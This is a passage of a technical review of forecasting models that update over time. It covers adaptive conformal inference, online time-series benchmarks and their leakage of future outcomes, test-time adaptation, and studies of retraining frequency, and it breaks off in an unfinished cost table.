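Refitting even a single neural network unit exactly requires the old data. Suppose a model has one parameter $c$ and predicts $\max(0, x - c)$, like a typical unit in a modern network. For an example $(x, y)$, the loss is $(y - x + c)^2$ when $c$ is below $x$, and the constant $y^2$ when $c$ is above it. The loss curve has a kink at $c = x$, where its slope changes by $2y$. After a million examples, the total loss can have a million kinks, whose positions give the inputs and whose slope changes give the outcomes, so no fixed-size record can reproduce the curve exactly.

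Near the current parameters, any smooth loss is roughly quadratic, and some penalties against forgetting rely on this approximation. But the approximation gets worse as the parameters move away. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix corresponding to $S$ would also have 500 billion distinct entries.

Part of a network can still have an exact summary. The last layer of most forecasting networks is linear, so the output is $\theta^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. If the operator fixes the earlier layers, the features act as ordinary inputs, and recursive least squares gives the exact discounted fit of the last layer to the whole past. With 512 features, $S$ has about 131,000 distinct numbers, which take up roughly half a megabyte. The update has no learning rate to tune and forgets old data only at the rate that $k$ sets. The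 same argument applies to the small linear forecaster that Lee and colleagues fit next to a fixed pretrained model, because it is also linear in its coefficients.

The drawback is that the last layer can only combine the features it receives. A demand network trained before rooftop solar may have learned to ignore cloud cover in mild weather. If its features do not distinguish cloudy days from clear ones, no choice of $\theta$ will restore the difference. Retraining the earlier layers would fix this, but it would make $S$ and $b$ useless, since they are sums over the old features and recomputing them requires the old inputs.

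### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator who cannot correct a forecast in time may still be able to state its uncertainty accurately. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal inference builds one from stored errors. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 300 MW, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 300 MW. The 90% holds for any forecasting model if the past and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but drift breaks this condition.

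Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair the method by updating one number. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let the interval at time $t$ use the $1 - \alpha_t$ quantile of the stored errors. After each outcome the method sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005 and narrows it. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses.

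The long-run guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. After $n$ steps, the share of misses satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{n\gamma}$$

Adding up all the updates shows that the total excess of misses equals how far $\alpha_t$ has fallen from its starting value, divided by $\gamma$. This fall is limited because the method makes the interval infinitely wide whenever $\alpha_t$ drops below 0. An infinite interval cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again.

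With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is $181/n$. Over a year of hourly forecasts, the miss rate is therefore between 7.9% and 12.1%, however the stream changes. Over a year of daily forecasts, the margin is 50 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate. Suppose the earlier demand forecaster, with its 13 hours of large errors a day, uses intervals of the same width all day. If the intervals never miss at night, they can miss 18% of the time during the day and still average 10%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over the stream a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

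The bound also does not limit how badly the intervals do just after a change. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and suddenly double in size, while the stored errors all date from before the change. The miss rate jumps from 10% to 41%. With $\gamma = 0.005$, it takes about 100 steps to fall to 16%, by which time there have been about 19 more misses than planned. A larger $\gamma$ reacts faster but makes the width of the intervals less stable.

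For individual moments, Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the average squared gap between the actual and target miss rates. The proof applies only to data from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state that changes at random determines the distribution. It also assumes that the stored errors stay fixed and that the process has been running long enough to settle. In the best case they consider, if the ideal value of $\alpha_t$ shifts by only 0.0001 per step, the bound with the most favourable $\gamma$ still allows a typical gap of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% target miss rate.

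Their tests were more encouraging than the bound. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over 500-day stretches. The fixed method clearly failed on at least four stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method did well on all 12. Its success depended on dividing each error by the model's volatility forecast, because coverage varied much more without that step.

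The theory also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next interval is issued, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. The long-run proof needs only a small change for a fixed delay of $H$ steps. Up to $H$ misses may not yet have been counted when $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, so $\alpha_t$ can fall further, and the bound grows by about $H/n$. For a year of hourly forecasts, a 24-hour delay raises the bound from 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points. The delay does more harm right after a sudden change, when a full day of intervals is issued at the old width before the first miss can widen the next one.

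## Benchmarks of forecasters that update as data arrives

Neural networks have no exact stored summary of past data, and the proofs describe how fast errors grow but not how large they are. Researchers therefore test whether a neural forecaster gains from updating by running it through a recorded stream and measuring its errors. Most have used the same few data sets and the same procedure since 2022, so their results are easy to compare. In early versions of the procedure, however, some of the largest gains came from training on values that did not yet exist at the time of the forecast.

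### The shared design

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the benchmark procedure, in which a forecaster trains on the early part of a series and then goes through the rest one step at a time. At each step it issues a forecast and updates its parameters with one gradient step on a single input-outcome pair. The score is the mean squared error over the whole stream. Later papers settled on using 20% of the series for training, 5% for choosing settings and 75% for testing.

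The table lists the five usual data sets, with sizes from Zhao and Shen.

| Data set | Contents | Series | Interval | Length of the first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | Load and temperature of an electricity transformer | 7 | 1 hour | 145 days |
| ETTm1 | The same measurements, more often | 7 | 15 minutes | 145 days |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings in 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 73 days |
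| ECL | Electricity use of individual clients, 2012–2014 | 321 | 1 hour | 219 days |
| Traffic | Occupancy of San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 1 hour | 146 days |

None of the training periods covers a full year. On Weather, the forecaster trains on data from January to mid-March and is tested on spring, summer and autumn. The benchmark therefore has a large covariate shift built in, and a method can do well on it without handling any concept drift.

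The procedure also standardizes each series using its training mean and standard deviation. A forecaster that always predicted the training mean would therefore get an MSE of about 1 if the series kept behaving as it did in training. Errors far above 1, which are common in these benchmarks, mean that some series have moved far from their training values.

### FSNet and OneNet

FSNet, the method that Pham and colleagues tested this way, builds on a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small filters along the lookback window layer by layer. Ordinary updating moves each parameter against its gradient, the rate at which the error rises with that parameter. Gradients from one example at a time are noisy, so a deep network learns slowly from a stream. FSNet adds a small adapter to each layer to speed this up:

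1. Keep a running average of the layer's gradient, $\hat{g} \leftarrow \gamma \hat{g} + (1-\gamma)\,g$, to smooth out the noise.
2. Feed this average to the adapter, which returns a short list of multipliers for the layer's weights and outputs.
3. Keep another running average with a smaller $\gamma$, so that it follows recent gradients more closely. If the two averages point in nearly opposite directions, treat this as a substantial change.
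4. After such a change, search a memory of 32 earlier lists of multipliers, blend the two most similar ones into the current list, and update the memory.

FSNet's memory is meant for recurring drift, and it helped in a simulation where the stream switched abruptly between processes and sometimes returned to an earlier one. With a one-step horizon, the MSE was 1.39 with the memory, 1.73 without it, and 3.32 when ordinary gradient steps set the multipliers. On a stream with gradual transitions, the memory made no real difference (1.76 with it and 1.73 without).

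OneNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, combines two forecasters. One models how each series depends on its own past, and the other models how the series depend on each other. OneNet averages their forecasts using weights based on recent errors. *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists the weighting rule as exponentiated gradient descent. In its usual form, this rule multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the forecaster's latest loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal, $\eta = 0.5$ and the losses are 1 and 2, the new weights are 0.62 and 0.38. OneNet also adjusts the weights with a component trained by reinforcement learning. In the official code, both forecasters are FSNets.

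### Training on outcomes from the future

Both methods assume the textbook online learning setting, in which the true value is revealed after each forecast. This assumption holds for a horizon of one step, so the simulation results above are sound. But with a longer horizon, the official code trains at time $t$ on the pair $(X_{t-1}, Y_{t-1})$, even though most of $Y_{t-1}$ has not been observed yet.

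*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this leakage. In the experiment described earlier, Zhao and Shen found that respecting the feedback delay raised the error by 107% on average. The original FSNet paper reports an MSE of 0.687 on ETTh2 with a 24-hour horizon. Zhao and Shen got the same MSE with leakage, but 3.079 when FSNet trained on the newest complete pair.

Removing the leakage also reversed the ranking of methods. The comparison includes PatchTST, a transformer that splits the lookback window into short patches. Zhao and Shen updated it with plain gradient steps.

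| Forecaster | ETTm1, $H=24$, with leakage | ETTm1, $H=24$, without | Average rise in MSE, 15 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneNet | 0.173 | 1.335 | 378% |
| PatchTST | 0.245 | 0.455 | 52% |
| FSNet | 0.584 | 0.763 | 111% |

OneNet went from best to worst. Zhao and Shen suggest that its many parameters made it overfit the newest examples, though its original lead may also have come from fitting the leaked values especially well.

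The 107% average is hard to reproduce from the published figures. The plain mean rise in MSE across the 45 comparisons is about 180%, while the mean rise in absolute error is 44%. Absolute error gives less weight to large misses than MSE does, so the leakage must have helped most with rare, large errors. For PatchTST, the gap in absolute error disappeared on ECL and was slightly reversed on Traffic.

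Zhang and colleagues had noticed the delay and also tested OneNet with only one forecast every $H$ steps, so that every value in a forecast had been observed before the next forecast was made. Zhao and Shen object that operators normally update their forecasts at every step, because nearer values are easier to predict.

### Why a late correction can do harm

Suppose a forecaster has a bias that wanders around zero with variance 1, and that biases $H$ steps apart have correlation $\rho$. An update can only use the bias from $H$ steps ago. If it removes a fraction $k$ of that old bias, the variance that remains is

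$$1 + k^2 - 2k\rho$$

The squared error is below 1 only if $k < 2\rho$, and it is lowest at $k = \rho$. When the bias is persistent, with $\rho = 0.9$, removing all of the old bias cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.2. When $\rho = 0.3$, the same correction raises it to 1.4, which is worse than not updating.

A longer horizon usually means a smaller $\rho$, and the results on ETTh2 fit this account. In Zhao and Shen's tests, plain gradient updates cut the error of PatchTST by 27% at a horizon of 24 hours, 16% at 48 and 7% at 96. Plain updates raised the error of the TCN at all three horizons, by 2% to 6%. OneNet built on the TCN did even worse at the longest horizon, with an error of 8.26 against 6.02 for the TCN without updates.

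### Training on partial outcomes and on similar examples

Some methods train the model before the whole outcome is known. Six hours after an hourly 24-hour forecast, the first six actual values have arrived. Act-Now fills in the other 18 with the model's latest forecast, then trains the model to bring its older forecast closer to the combined values. This assumes that newer forecasts are better than older ones. Act-Now also keeps earlier complete outcomes in a separate buffer, and a copy of the model can train on them on another device.

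The filled-in values contain no new outcomes, and they will be poor if the model is out of date. Even the real partial outcomes add little. Zhao and Shen trained on every partly known pair at each step and found only an insignificant improvement, with up to 96 times the computation.

Liang and colleagues tested Act-Now without leakage on mobile-phone traffic from thousands of base stations. On data from a Chinese city with a 24-step horizon, its MSE was 2.55, compared with 3.05 for a fixed model and 10.39 for FSNet. The gap between FSNet and the fixed model may partly reflect their different architectures, because the fixed model used the team's own network, Lade, while FSNet used a TCN.

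DSOF, presented by Lau, Shao and Yeung in 2025, also avoids leakage. According to Li and colleagues, a slow stream trains on complete outcomes and replays stored examples, while a fast stream uses later forecasts as stand-ins for values that have not arrived. In their tests on the five data sets, DSOF had the lowest error of all the methods for the TCN on ECL at 24 hours. With PatchTST, it had a higher error than the same model without updates in 13 of 15 settings, and with iTransformer, a transformer that relates the series to each other, in 12 of 15. DSOF might do better with settings chosen by its own developers than it did in these tests by a rival team.

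When SOLID (2024) detects a change, it picks recent input-outcome pairs whose lookback windows resemble the current one and fine-tunes only the final layer on them. Zhao and Shen's variant, SOLID++, fine-tunes all parameters and keeps the changes for later forecasts, which worked better in their long test streams. SOLID can still select examples from before a concept drift, when similar inputs had different outcomes.

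### PROCEED and Unmix Drift

PROCEED, Zhao and Shen's own method, estimates how much has changed during the delay and adjusts the model before it forecasts. At each time $t$ it does the following:

1. Take one gradient step on the newest complete pair $(X_{t-H}, Y_{t-H})$.
2. Encode that pair as a list of numbers $c_{t-H}$ and the current input $X_t$ as another list $c_t$. The difference $\delta = c_t - c_{t-H}$ is the estimated drift.
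3. Feed $\delta$ to a small network, the generator, which returns two short lists $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each layer. Multiply the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\alpha_i \beta_j$.
4. Forecast with the rescaled weights, then restore the weights from step 1.

The short lists of multipliers keep the generator small. A layer with 512 rows and 512 columns has 262,144 weights but needs 1,024 multipliers. Zhao and Shen calculate that a direct map from 100 drift features to a million parameters would have 100 million parameters.

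Zhao and Shen train the generator on historical data before deployment. They shuffle the data so that training covers shifts between many different periods, including shifts that never occurred in the original order. They then freeze the encoders and the generator, because the outcome needed to check an adjustment is not yet known. When they removed the adjustment and kept only the gradient step, the MSE rose by 4.9% with PatchTST and 7.3% with iTransformer.

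Since the generator is frozen, steps 2 to 4 amount to a larger fixed network with inputs $X_{t-H}$, $Y_{t-H}$ and $X_t$. Only step 1 learns from the stream. The generator cannot learn the right adjustment for a change that lies outside the patterns in the shuffled history.

Huang and colleagues tested how much an adapter improves forecasts when it stops learning after training. In their method, ADAPT-Z, the adapter corrects the features inside the forecaster, using the current features and gradients of recent forecasts whose outcomes are known. They trained the adapter on the training data, then froze both it and the forecaster. This frozen version had a lower error than the original iTransformer on all 13 data sets. On Traffic, the MSE was 0.355 for the original, 0.322 with the frozen adapter and 0.320 when the adapter kept learning. On solar power data, the errors were 0.124, 0.114 and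 0.089 in the same order, so continued learning provided most of the gain. Some of the frozen version's advantage may come from its three extra rounds of training.

Unmix Drift, from Li and colleagues, changes how PROCEED measures drift. PROCEED averages its features across all series before comparing the old and current states, so opposite changes in different series can cancel out. Unmix Drift splits the features into two learned components, compares each with its earlier value, then combines the differences, giving more weight to the component that changed more. It also trains its modules one after another on the validation data, since each depends on the output of the one before.

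Across three base models, five data sets and three horizons, Unmix Drift had a lower MSE than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average, when compared with the PROCEED errors that Li and colleagues list. Compared with the PROCEED errors that Zhao and Shen published, it had a lower MSE in only 28. Li and colleagues' PROCEED errors come from a new run and are often higher than Zhao and Shen's, while their errors for fixed models, plain updates, FSNet, OneNet and SOLID++ match Zhao and Shen's exactly.

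The largest reported gain, 12.0%, is for the TCN on Traffic at 96 hours, where PROCEED had an MSE of 0.574 in the new run. Zhao and Shen reported 0.511, which would cut the gain to about 1%. The three Traffic error values for PROCEED with the TCN are also identical to those for DSOF, which suggests a copying mistake. Unmix Drift may still be slightly better than PROCEED, but the evidence is weaker than 44 out of 45 implies.

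PROCEED and Unmix Drift run more slowly than plain updates, though the difference hardly matters for hourly data. For iTransformer on ECL, Li and colleagues measured 16 milliseconds per step for plain updates, 41 for PROCEED and 43 for Unmix Drift.

### What each method has to store

The methods need different amounts of past data, which determines whether an operator can use them when the old data is gone or private.

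| Method | What it trains on during the stream | Past data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient updates | Newest complete pair | The last $L + H$ values |
| FSNet, OneNet | Newest complete pair | The last $L + H$ values, plus averaged gradients and stored multipliers |
| SOLID | Past pairs similar to the current input | A store of past pairs to search |
| Act-Now | Partial outcomes, its own forecasts and earlier complete outcomes | A buffer that holds each recent value once |
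| DSOF | New values and replayed examples | A replay buffer |
| PROCEED | Newest complete pair | The last $L + H$ values; before deployment, the shuffled training history |
| Unmix Drift | Newest complete pair | As for PROCEED, plus a validation stream before deployment |

For PatchTST with a lookback window of 512 hours and a horizon of 96, $L + H$ is 608 values per series, or about 25 days. Plain updates can therefore run even when data must be deleted after a short time. PROCEED can too once it is running, but an operator who receives a trained forecaster without its data cannot build PROCEED's generator without historical data of their own.

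### The gain depends on the base model

Zhao and Shen report that PROCEED cuts forecast errors by an average of 21.9% across three base models, but the reduction varies widely between them. The last two columns of the table give the mean reduction in MSE relative to the same model without updates, over five data sets and three horizons.

| Base model | ECL, $H=24$: fixed | Plain updates | PROCEED | Mean reduction, plain updates | Mean reduction, PROCEED |
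|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 57.78 | 6.32 | 5.91 | 43% | 53% |
| PatchTST | 4.21 | 4.14 | 3.96 | 8% | 12% |
| iTransformer | 4.08 | 4.06 | 3.90 | 9% | 15% |

On ECL, plain updates remove 89% of the TCN's error but less than 2% of PatchTST's. A fixed PatchTST has lower error than every updated version of the TCN, so an operator with a fixed TCN would reduce error more by switching to PatchTST than by updating the TCN.

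The TCN's squared error of 57.78 comes mostly from a small share of forecasts that are off by many standard deviations, since its mean absolute error is only 0.66. Updates cut the squared error by 89% but the absolute error by only 39%. A few clients probably used far more electricity in the test period than in the training period.

Act-Now's gains on data from Milan's mobile network also depended on how accurate the model was without updates. At a 24-step horizon, Act-Now cut the error of Informer, an older transformer, by 56%, from 12.03 to 5.33. For the strongest models that Liang and colleagues tested, the reduction was 2% or 3%. The error of their own network, Lade, fell by 2% in this comparison and by 23% in another at the same horizon, because the version without updates had an error of 1.84 in the first and 2.33 in the second.

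Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) is a natural suspect for the gap between old and new models. It rescales each lookback window by its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, forecasts the rescaled series, and then reverses the scaling:

$$\hat{Y} = m + s \cdot f\!\left(\frac{X - m}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a client used about 10 kW in the training period and now uses about 500 kW, with a standard deviation of 50 within the window. Without RevIN, the network receives inputs far outside anything it trained on. With RevIN, it receives ordinary values around zero, and if it predicts 0.4, the forecast is 520 kW. RevIN thus handles a change in level or spread with no change to the parameters, which is why fresh inputs can replace so much updating. (Full versions also learn a scale and an offset for each series.)

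RevIN does not explain the gap in these results, because Zhao and Shen state that they added it to every base model, including the TCN. The models differ in architecture and in lookback window, which was 60 steps for the TCN and 512 for the other two. In hourly data, 60 steps is two and a half days, so the TCN could not compare a Monday with the previous Monday. Zhao and Shen did not vary the window and the architecture separately, so it is unclear from their results which matters more. It is also odd that a network with RevIN had such large errors on ECL, since RevIN is designed for this kind of change in level.

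Normalisation also has drawbacks. It removes the level of the window, which may be informative. For example, demand can follow a different evening pattern on a day when it is already high. Huang and colleagues added another normalisation method, Dish-TS, to an iTransformer that already had RevIN. The error fell from 0.140 to 0.094 on one road-traffic dataset but doubled from 0.039 to 0.079 on exchange rates.

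The length of the training period matters as well. Huang and colleagues call the usual split unrealistic because nobody would run a forecaster on the transformer data for the whole test period, about 18 months, without retraining it. They trained on 60% of each series and tested on the last 30%, with horizons of up to 48 steps. ADAPT-Z reduced the error of three modern base models by 1% to 13%, with a median of 4.5% across the 13 data sets. An operator with a modern forecaster and a few years of data should probably expect a reduction closer to this than to the 21.9% average from the short-training design.

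### Adapting around a fixed forecaster

Another group of methods, called test-time adaptation, leaves the forecaster's parameters fixed and trains small modules around it. TAFAS, from 2025, uses one module to adjust the lookback window before it enters the forecaster and another to adjust the resulting forecast. Both train on the complete outcomes of earlier forecasts and the outcomes observed so far for the latest forecasts. TAFAS sets how long to wait for these partial outcomes based on the main cycle in the data, such as a daily cycle.

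For the seven transformer series and a horizon of 720 steps, the modules in TAFAS have 3.7 million parameters, while a linear forecaster that maps 96 inputs to 720 outputs has about 70,000. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETSA, which reduces the modules to 110,000 parameters by writing each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. PETSA's loss function also gives less weight to outliers and rewards forecasts that reproduce the cycles in the data.

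On ETTh1, another set of hourly transformer data, TAFAS and PETSA performed almost equally well, reducing the error by only 2% to 3%. Medeiros and colleagues averaged the MSE over horizons from 96 to 720 steps. For iTransformer, the average was 0.557 without adaptation, 0.541 with TAFAS and 0.538 with PETSA. For PatchTST, the corresponding averages were 0.546, 0.533 and 0.532.

COSA (2026) adjusts only the output, using a summary of recent outcomes. Wang and colleagues found a timing problem in COSA. It processes forecasts in batches and updates on each batch's outcomes before starting the next. With batches of 24 hourly forecasts and a 96-hour horizon, a batch's last outcome arrives 119 hours after the batch starts, but the next batch starts after 24 hours. Updating on all of the outcomes would therefore use values up to 95 hours into the future. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much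 this contributes to COSA's reported accuracy.

Their criticism of TAFAS and PETSA, published in May 2026, is that partial outcomes generally help more as new inputs to the fixed forecaster than as training data for revising an old forecast. In batches of 97 forecasts, many from the middle of the batch matched or beat the revised first forecast, even though they used only some of the 96 new values.

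To test whether TAFAS needs partial outcomes, Wang and colleagues reran it on ETTh1 with complete outcomes only. The error changed by less than 1% in 18 of 20 settings. In the other two, both at the longest horizon of 720 steps, the original version was better by 1.6% and 2.5%. Complete outcomes arrive a month late at that horizon, so partial ones can help most there.

Adapting on complete outcomes still beat a fixed forecaster with fresh inputs, the comparison that matters most to an operator. Wang and colleagues' method, FAC, adjusts the strength and timing of each cycle in the input and the forecast. It has 11,494 parameters, compared with 3.7 million for TAFAS. At a horizon of 96 steps, FAC cut iTransformer's error by 10% on ETTm1 and by 2% on ETTh1.

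### Updates without any outcomes

The methods so far wait for at least some outcomes. Test-time adaptation for image classifiers usually does without them, and Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tried the same on financial data. They trained a TCN to predict whether a price would rise or fall the next day and ran it on two US stock funds, SPY and QQQ, and the euro–dollar rate from 2020 to 2025. They compared no adaptation with two label-free methods:

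- Recompute the averages and variances that the network's normalisation layers use, based on recent inputs, without any training.
- Train the scale and offset in those layers so that the network's predictions become more confident and change less when the input changes slightly.

On both stock funds, recomputing the statistics gave significantly lower losses than no adaptation, while the trained version gave significantly higher ones. On QQQ, the trained version predicted the direction correctly 46.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% without adaptation and 52.5% with recomputed statistics.

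The training probably does harm because it rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. If the direction is close to a coin toss, the best forecast is about 50%, and pushing it towards certainty raises the loss. The results for SPY fit this explanation, because the trained version was right slightly more often than the fixed model (51.2% against 50.4%) but had a significantly higher loss.

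The study covers at most about 1,500 trading days, so the standard error of each accuracy is 1.3 percentage points and most of the differences in accuracy could be chance. The result for the euro–dollar rate is also unclear, because Wu and colleagues describe the recomputed statistics as significantly better while the sign of their test statistic indicates the opposite. On simulated shifts in the transformer data, the trained version reduced errors when the level and spread of the series drifted slowly. This is a covariate shift, the only kind of change that an update without outcomes can be expected to correct.

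## Comparisons of retraining schedules

The methods in the previous section adjust a forecaster at almost every step. Many operators take the simpler approach of refitting the whole model on a schedule, with the newest data included. Each retraining takes computing and staff time, so they need to know how often it is worth doing. On retail data it rarely is, which seems to contradict the gains from updating in the online benchmarks.

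### A year of retail sales

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasters on two sets of sales records. One has 28,298 daily series, each for a single product in a single Walmart store. The other has 15,053 weekly series from mostly online sellers. All ten are global models, meaning each trains on all the series in a dataset at once. Five are conventional methods (linear regression and four based on decision trees) and five are neural networks. Two of the ten, random forest and an LSTM network, were so slow that Zanotti ran them only on the weekly data.

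Zanotti compared ten retraining schedules on the daily data, from retraining every 7 days to never retraining. Each model made a new 28-day forecast every day for 364 days. On the weekly data, the schedules ranged from retraining every week to never retraining, and the models forecast 13 weeks ahead over a 52-week test. Each retraining used all the data up to that date. The error measure is a model's root mean squared error divided by that of a rule that repeats an earlier value.

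For every model except CatBoost, one of the tree methods, point forecast error on the daily data stayed almost flat across the retraining schedules and rose by less than 5% even without any retraining. On the weekly data, retraining less often than every week reduced the error.

Prediction intervals got worse by a larger margin. On the daily data, their error grew steadily as retraining became less frequent, by up to 5% or 6%, although the differences were not statistically significant when models were retrained at least every month or two. On the weekly data, the intervals improved at first, then began to get worse when retraining was around four weeks apart. Zanotti built the intervals with conformal inference. Adaptive conformal inference might avoid some of this loss without retraining, but Zanotti did not test it.

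Compared with weekly retraining, monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75%, roughly as expected when a model is fitted 12 or 13 times a year instead of 52. Never retraining cut it by about 90%. For neural networks on the daily data, the reduction levelled off at about 50%, probably because the measured time includes producing the forecasts, which is necessary even without retraining. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, and computing at $3.50 an hour, Zanotti estimates average costs of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none.

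### What the retail result leaves open

Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand but assumes that stability rather than measuring it. Several features of the study's design would also make retraining look unimportant.

The models received fresh inputs even when they were not retrained. For the conventional models, these included recent sales and rolling averages, which the software Zanotti used can recalculate without retraining, according to Nixtla's *Incremental forecasting*.

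Retraining on the whole record also responds slowly to drift. For a series with two years of history, another month adds about 4% to the data. If the mapping changed last month, most of the data used for retraining still reflects the old mapping. The experiment therefore can't show what an operator would gain by refitting on a short recent window.

Averages can hide the series that did change. If the error doubled for 5% of the daily series (about 1,400) and stayed the same for the rest, the average would rise by only 5%. Noise can also hide changes, since many products sell nothing on most days and much of the error on such series is unpredictable. If 95% of a model's mean squared error is noise and the other 5% doubles, the root mean squared error rises by about 2.5%.

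### Stable forecasts and models for single series

Besides adding to computing bills, retraining can change forecasts that planners have already acted on. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much the forecast for a given day changed from one run to the next. The study added 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Point forecasts were as stable or more stable when models were retrained less often, most clearly for CatBoost and two of the neural networks, and accuracy again changed little. For daily data, the retraining schedule hardly affected the stability of prediction intervals.

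The follow-up also fitted exponential smoothing separately to each Walmart series. Its error rose steadily as refitting became less frequent, while its forecasts became more stable. Zanotti concludes that global models tolerate infrequent retraining because they learn patterns that many series share.

In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2023) compared ways of updating exponential smoothing models on two large sets of monthly and daily series. Their scenarios ranged from reselecting the model's form and parameters at every review to changing nothing. Intermediate scenarios, such as re-estimating some parameters but keeping the form, matched or beat full updating with much less computation. This conclusion is milder than the previous one but compatible with it, since a model can do without full refitting and still get worse with no refitting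 at all. But it weakens the idea that only global models can skip updates.

### Why the online benchmarks disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Zanotti reports root mean squared error (RMSE), while the online benchmarks report its square, MSE. A 5% rise in RMSE is about a 10% rise in MSE, so frequent retraining in the retail study cut MSE by at most about 9%. In Zhao and Shen's tests, plain updates cut the MSE of two modern forecasters by 8% and 9% on average. The older TCN was the outlier, with a 43% cut.

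Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, ran a comparison that falls between the two designs. They trained DLinear (a linear model), iTransformer, and TimesNet (a convolutional network) on 60% or 70% of each of eight standard data sets, then compared a fixed version of each model with one retrained at regular intervals. Each retraining started from the current parameters and used the latest 1,000 steps. The table gives the reduction in MSE from regular retraining, calculated from their results. Negative numbers mean that retraining increased the error.

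| Data set (number of series) | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (7) | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| ETTh2 (7) | 7% | 1% | −6% |
| ETTm1 (7) | 1% | 17% | 26% |
| ETTm2 (7) | 9% | 3% | 9% |
| Exchange rates (8) | 12% | −6% | 8% |
| Weather (21) | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Electricity (321) | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Traffic (862) | 2% | 0% | 23% |

These numbers help to test four explanations for the larger gains in the online benchmarks.

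**Length of the initial training data.** The online benchmarks train on less than a year of data, so updates partly supply ordinary training data that the model should have had from the start. iTransformer gained 9% on average in those benchmarks, compared with 2% in the table. Huang and colleagues, who also trained on 60% of the data, found a median gain of 4.5%. This is only a rough comparison because the updating methods and data sets differ, but the results all suggest that updating helps less after longer initial training. Length can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three forecasters still gained 17% and 26% on ETTm1 after training on about a year of data.

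**Strength of the base model.** On Traffic, retraining cut TimesNet's MSE from 0.600 to 0.463 but left iTransformer's at 0.475, so the weaker model had more to gain. Strong models can still benefit from updates. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) reports consistent MSE reductions for five large pretrained forecasters, using an adapter that learns whenever a forecast's complete outcome arrives. In the retail study, even linear regression lost little accuracy without retraining, so the strength of the base model does not explain why retraining mattered little there.

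**Amount of drift.** Zhao and Shen found no significant concept drift between each test example and the training example just before it on the Electricity and Traffic data. They suspect that updating helps mainly in rare cases where a fixed model is far off, which would fit the TCN's few very large errors. Retraining clearly helps when drift is large. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) switched the rule linking inputs to labels halfway through simulated streams. A linear classifier that never retrained was then right 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one retrained on a schedule. Judging by the flat errors, neither of Zanotti's test years contained such a change across most of its series.

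**Training across many series.** The exponential smoothing result supports this explanation, as do the small gains of DLinear and iTransformer on Electricity and Traffic, the data sets with the most series. TimesNet's 23% gain on Traffic is evidence against it. Zhao and Shen also found little drift in Electricity and Traffic, so this explanation is hard to separate from low drift.

Drift and a weak base model probably explain most of the largest gains, and short training records add to them. The effect of having many series is less certain. None of these studies varied one factor on the same data while holding the other three fixed, so any estimate of how much each factor contributed is a guess.

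### When retraining pays for itself

Zanotti prices the computing time that rarer retraining saves, but not the errors it adds. A sensible schedule has to weigh the two. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses the term "staleness cost" for the loss that comes from keeping an old model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula. Let $c$ be the price of one retraining, $e$ the cost of one unit of loss on one forecast, and $N$ the number of forecasts per period. The total cost over $T$ periods with $R$ retrainings is

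$$eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{loss}_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here $\text{loss}_t$ is the average loss in period $t$ of the model in use. The ratio $\alpha$ is the amount of loss that one retraining must prevent to be worthwhile.

As an example with invented costs, suppose that each megawatt of average error costs a utility $50 a week and that retraining costs $400. Then $\alpha$ is 8, so each retraining has to save 8 megawatt-weeks of error. Suppose also that a model's error grows by 1 MW for every week since its last retraining. If the utility retrains every $m$ weeks, the average weekly cost of retraining and staleness is

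$$\frac{400}{m} + 50 \cdot \frac{m-1}{2}$$

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining, per week | Extra error, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
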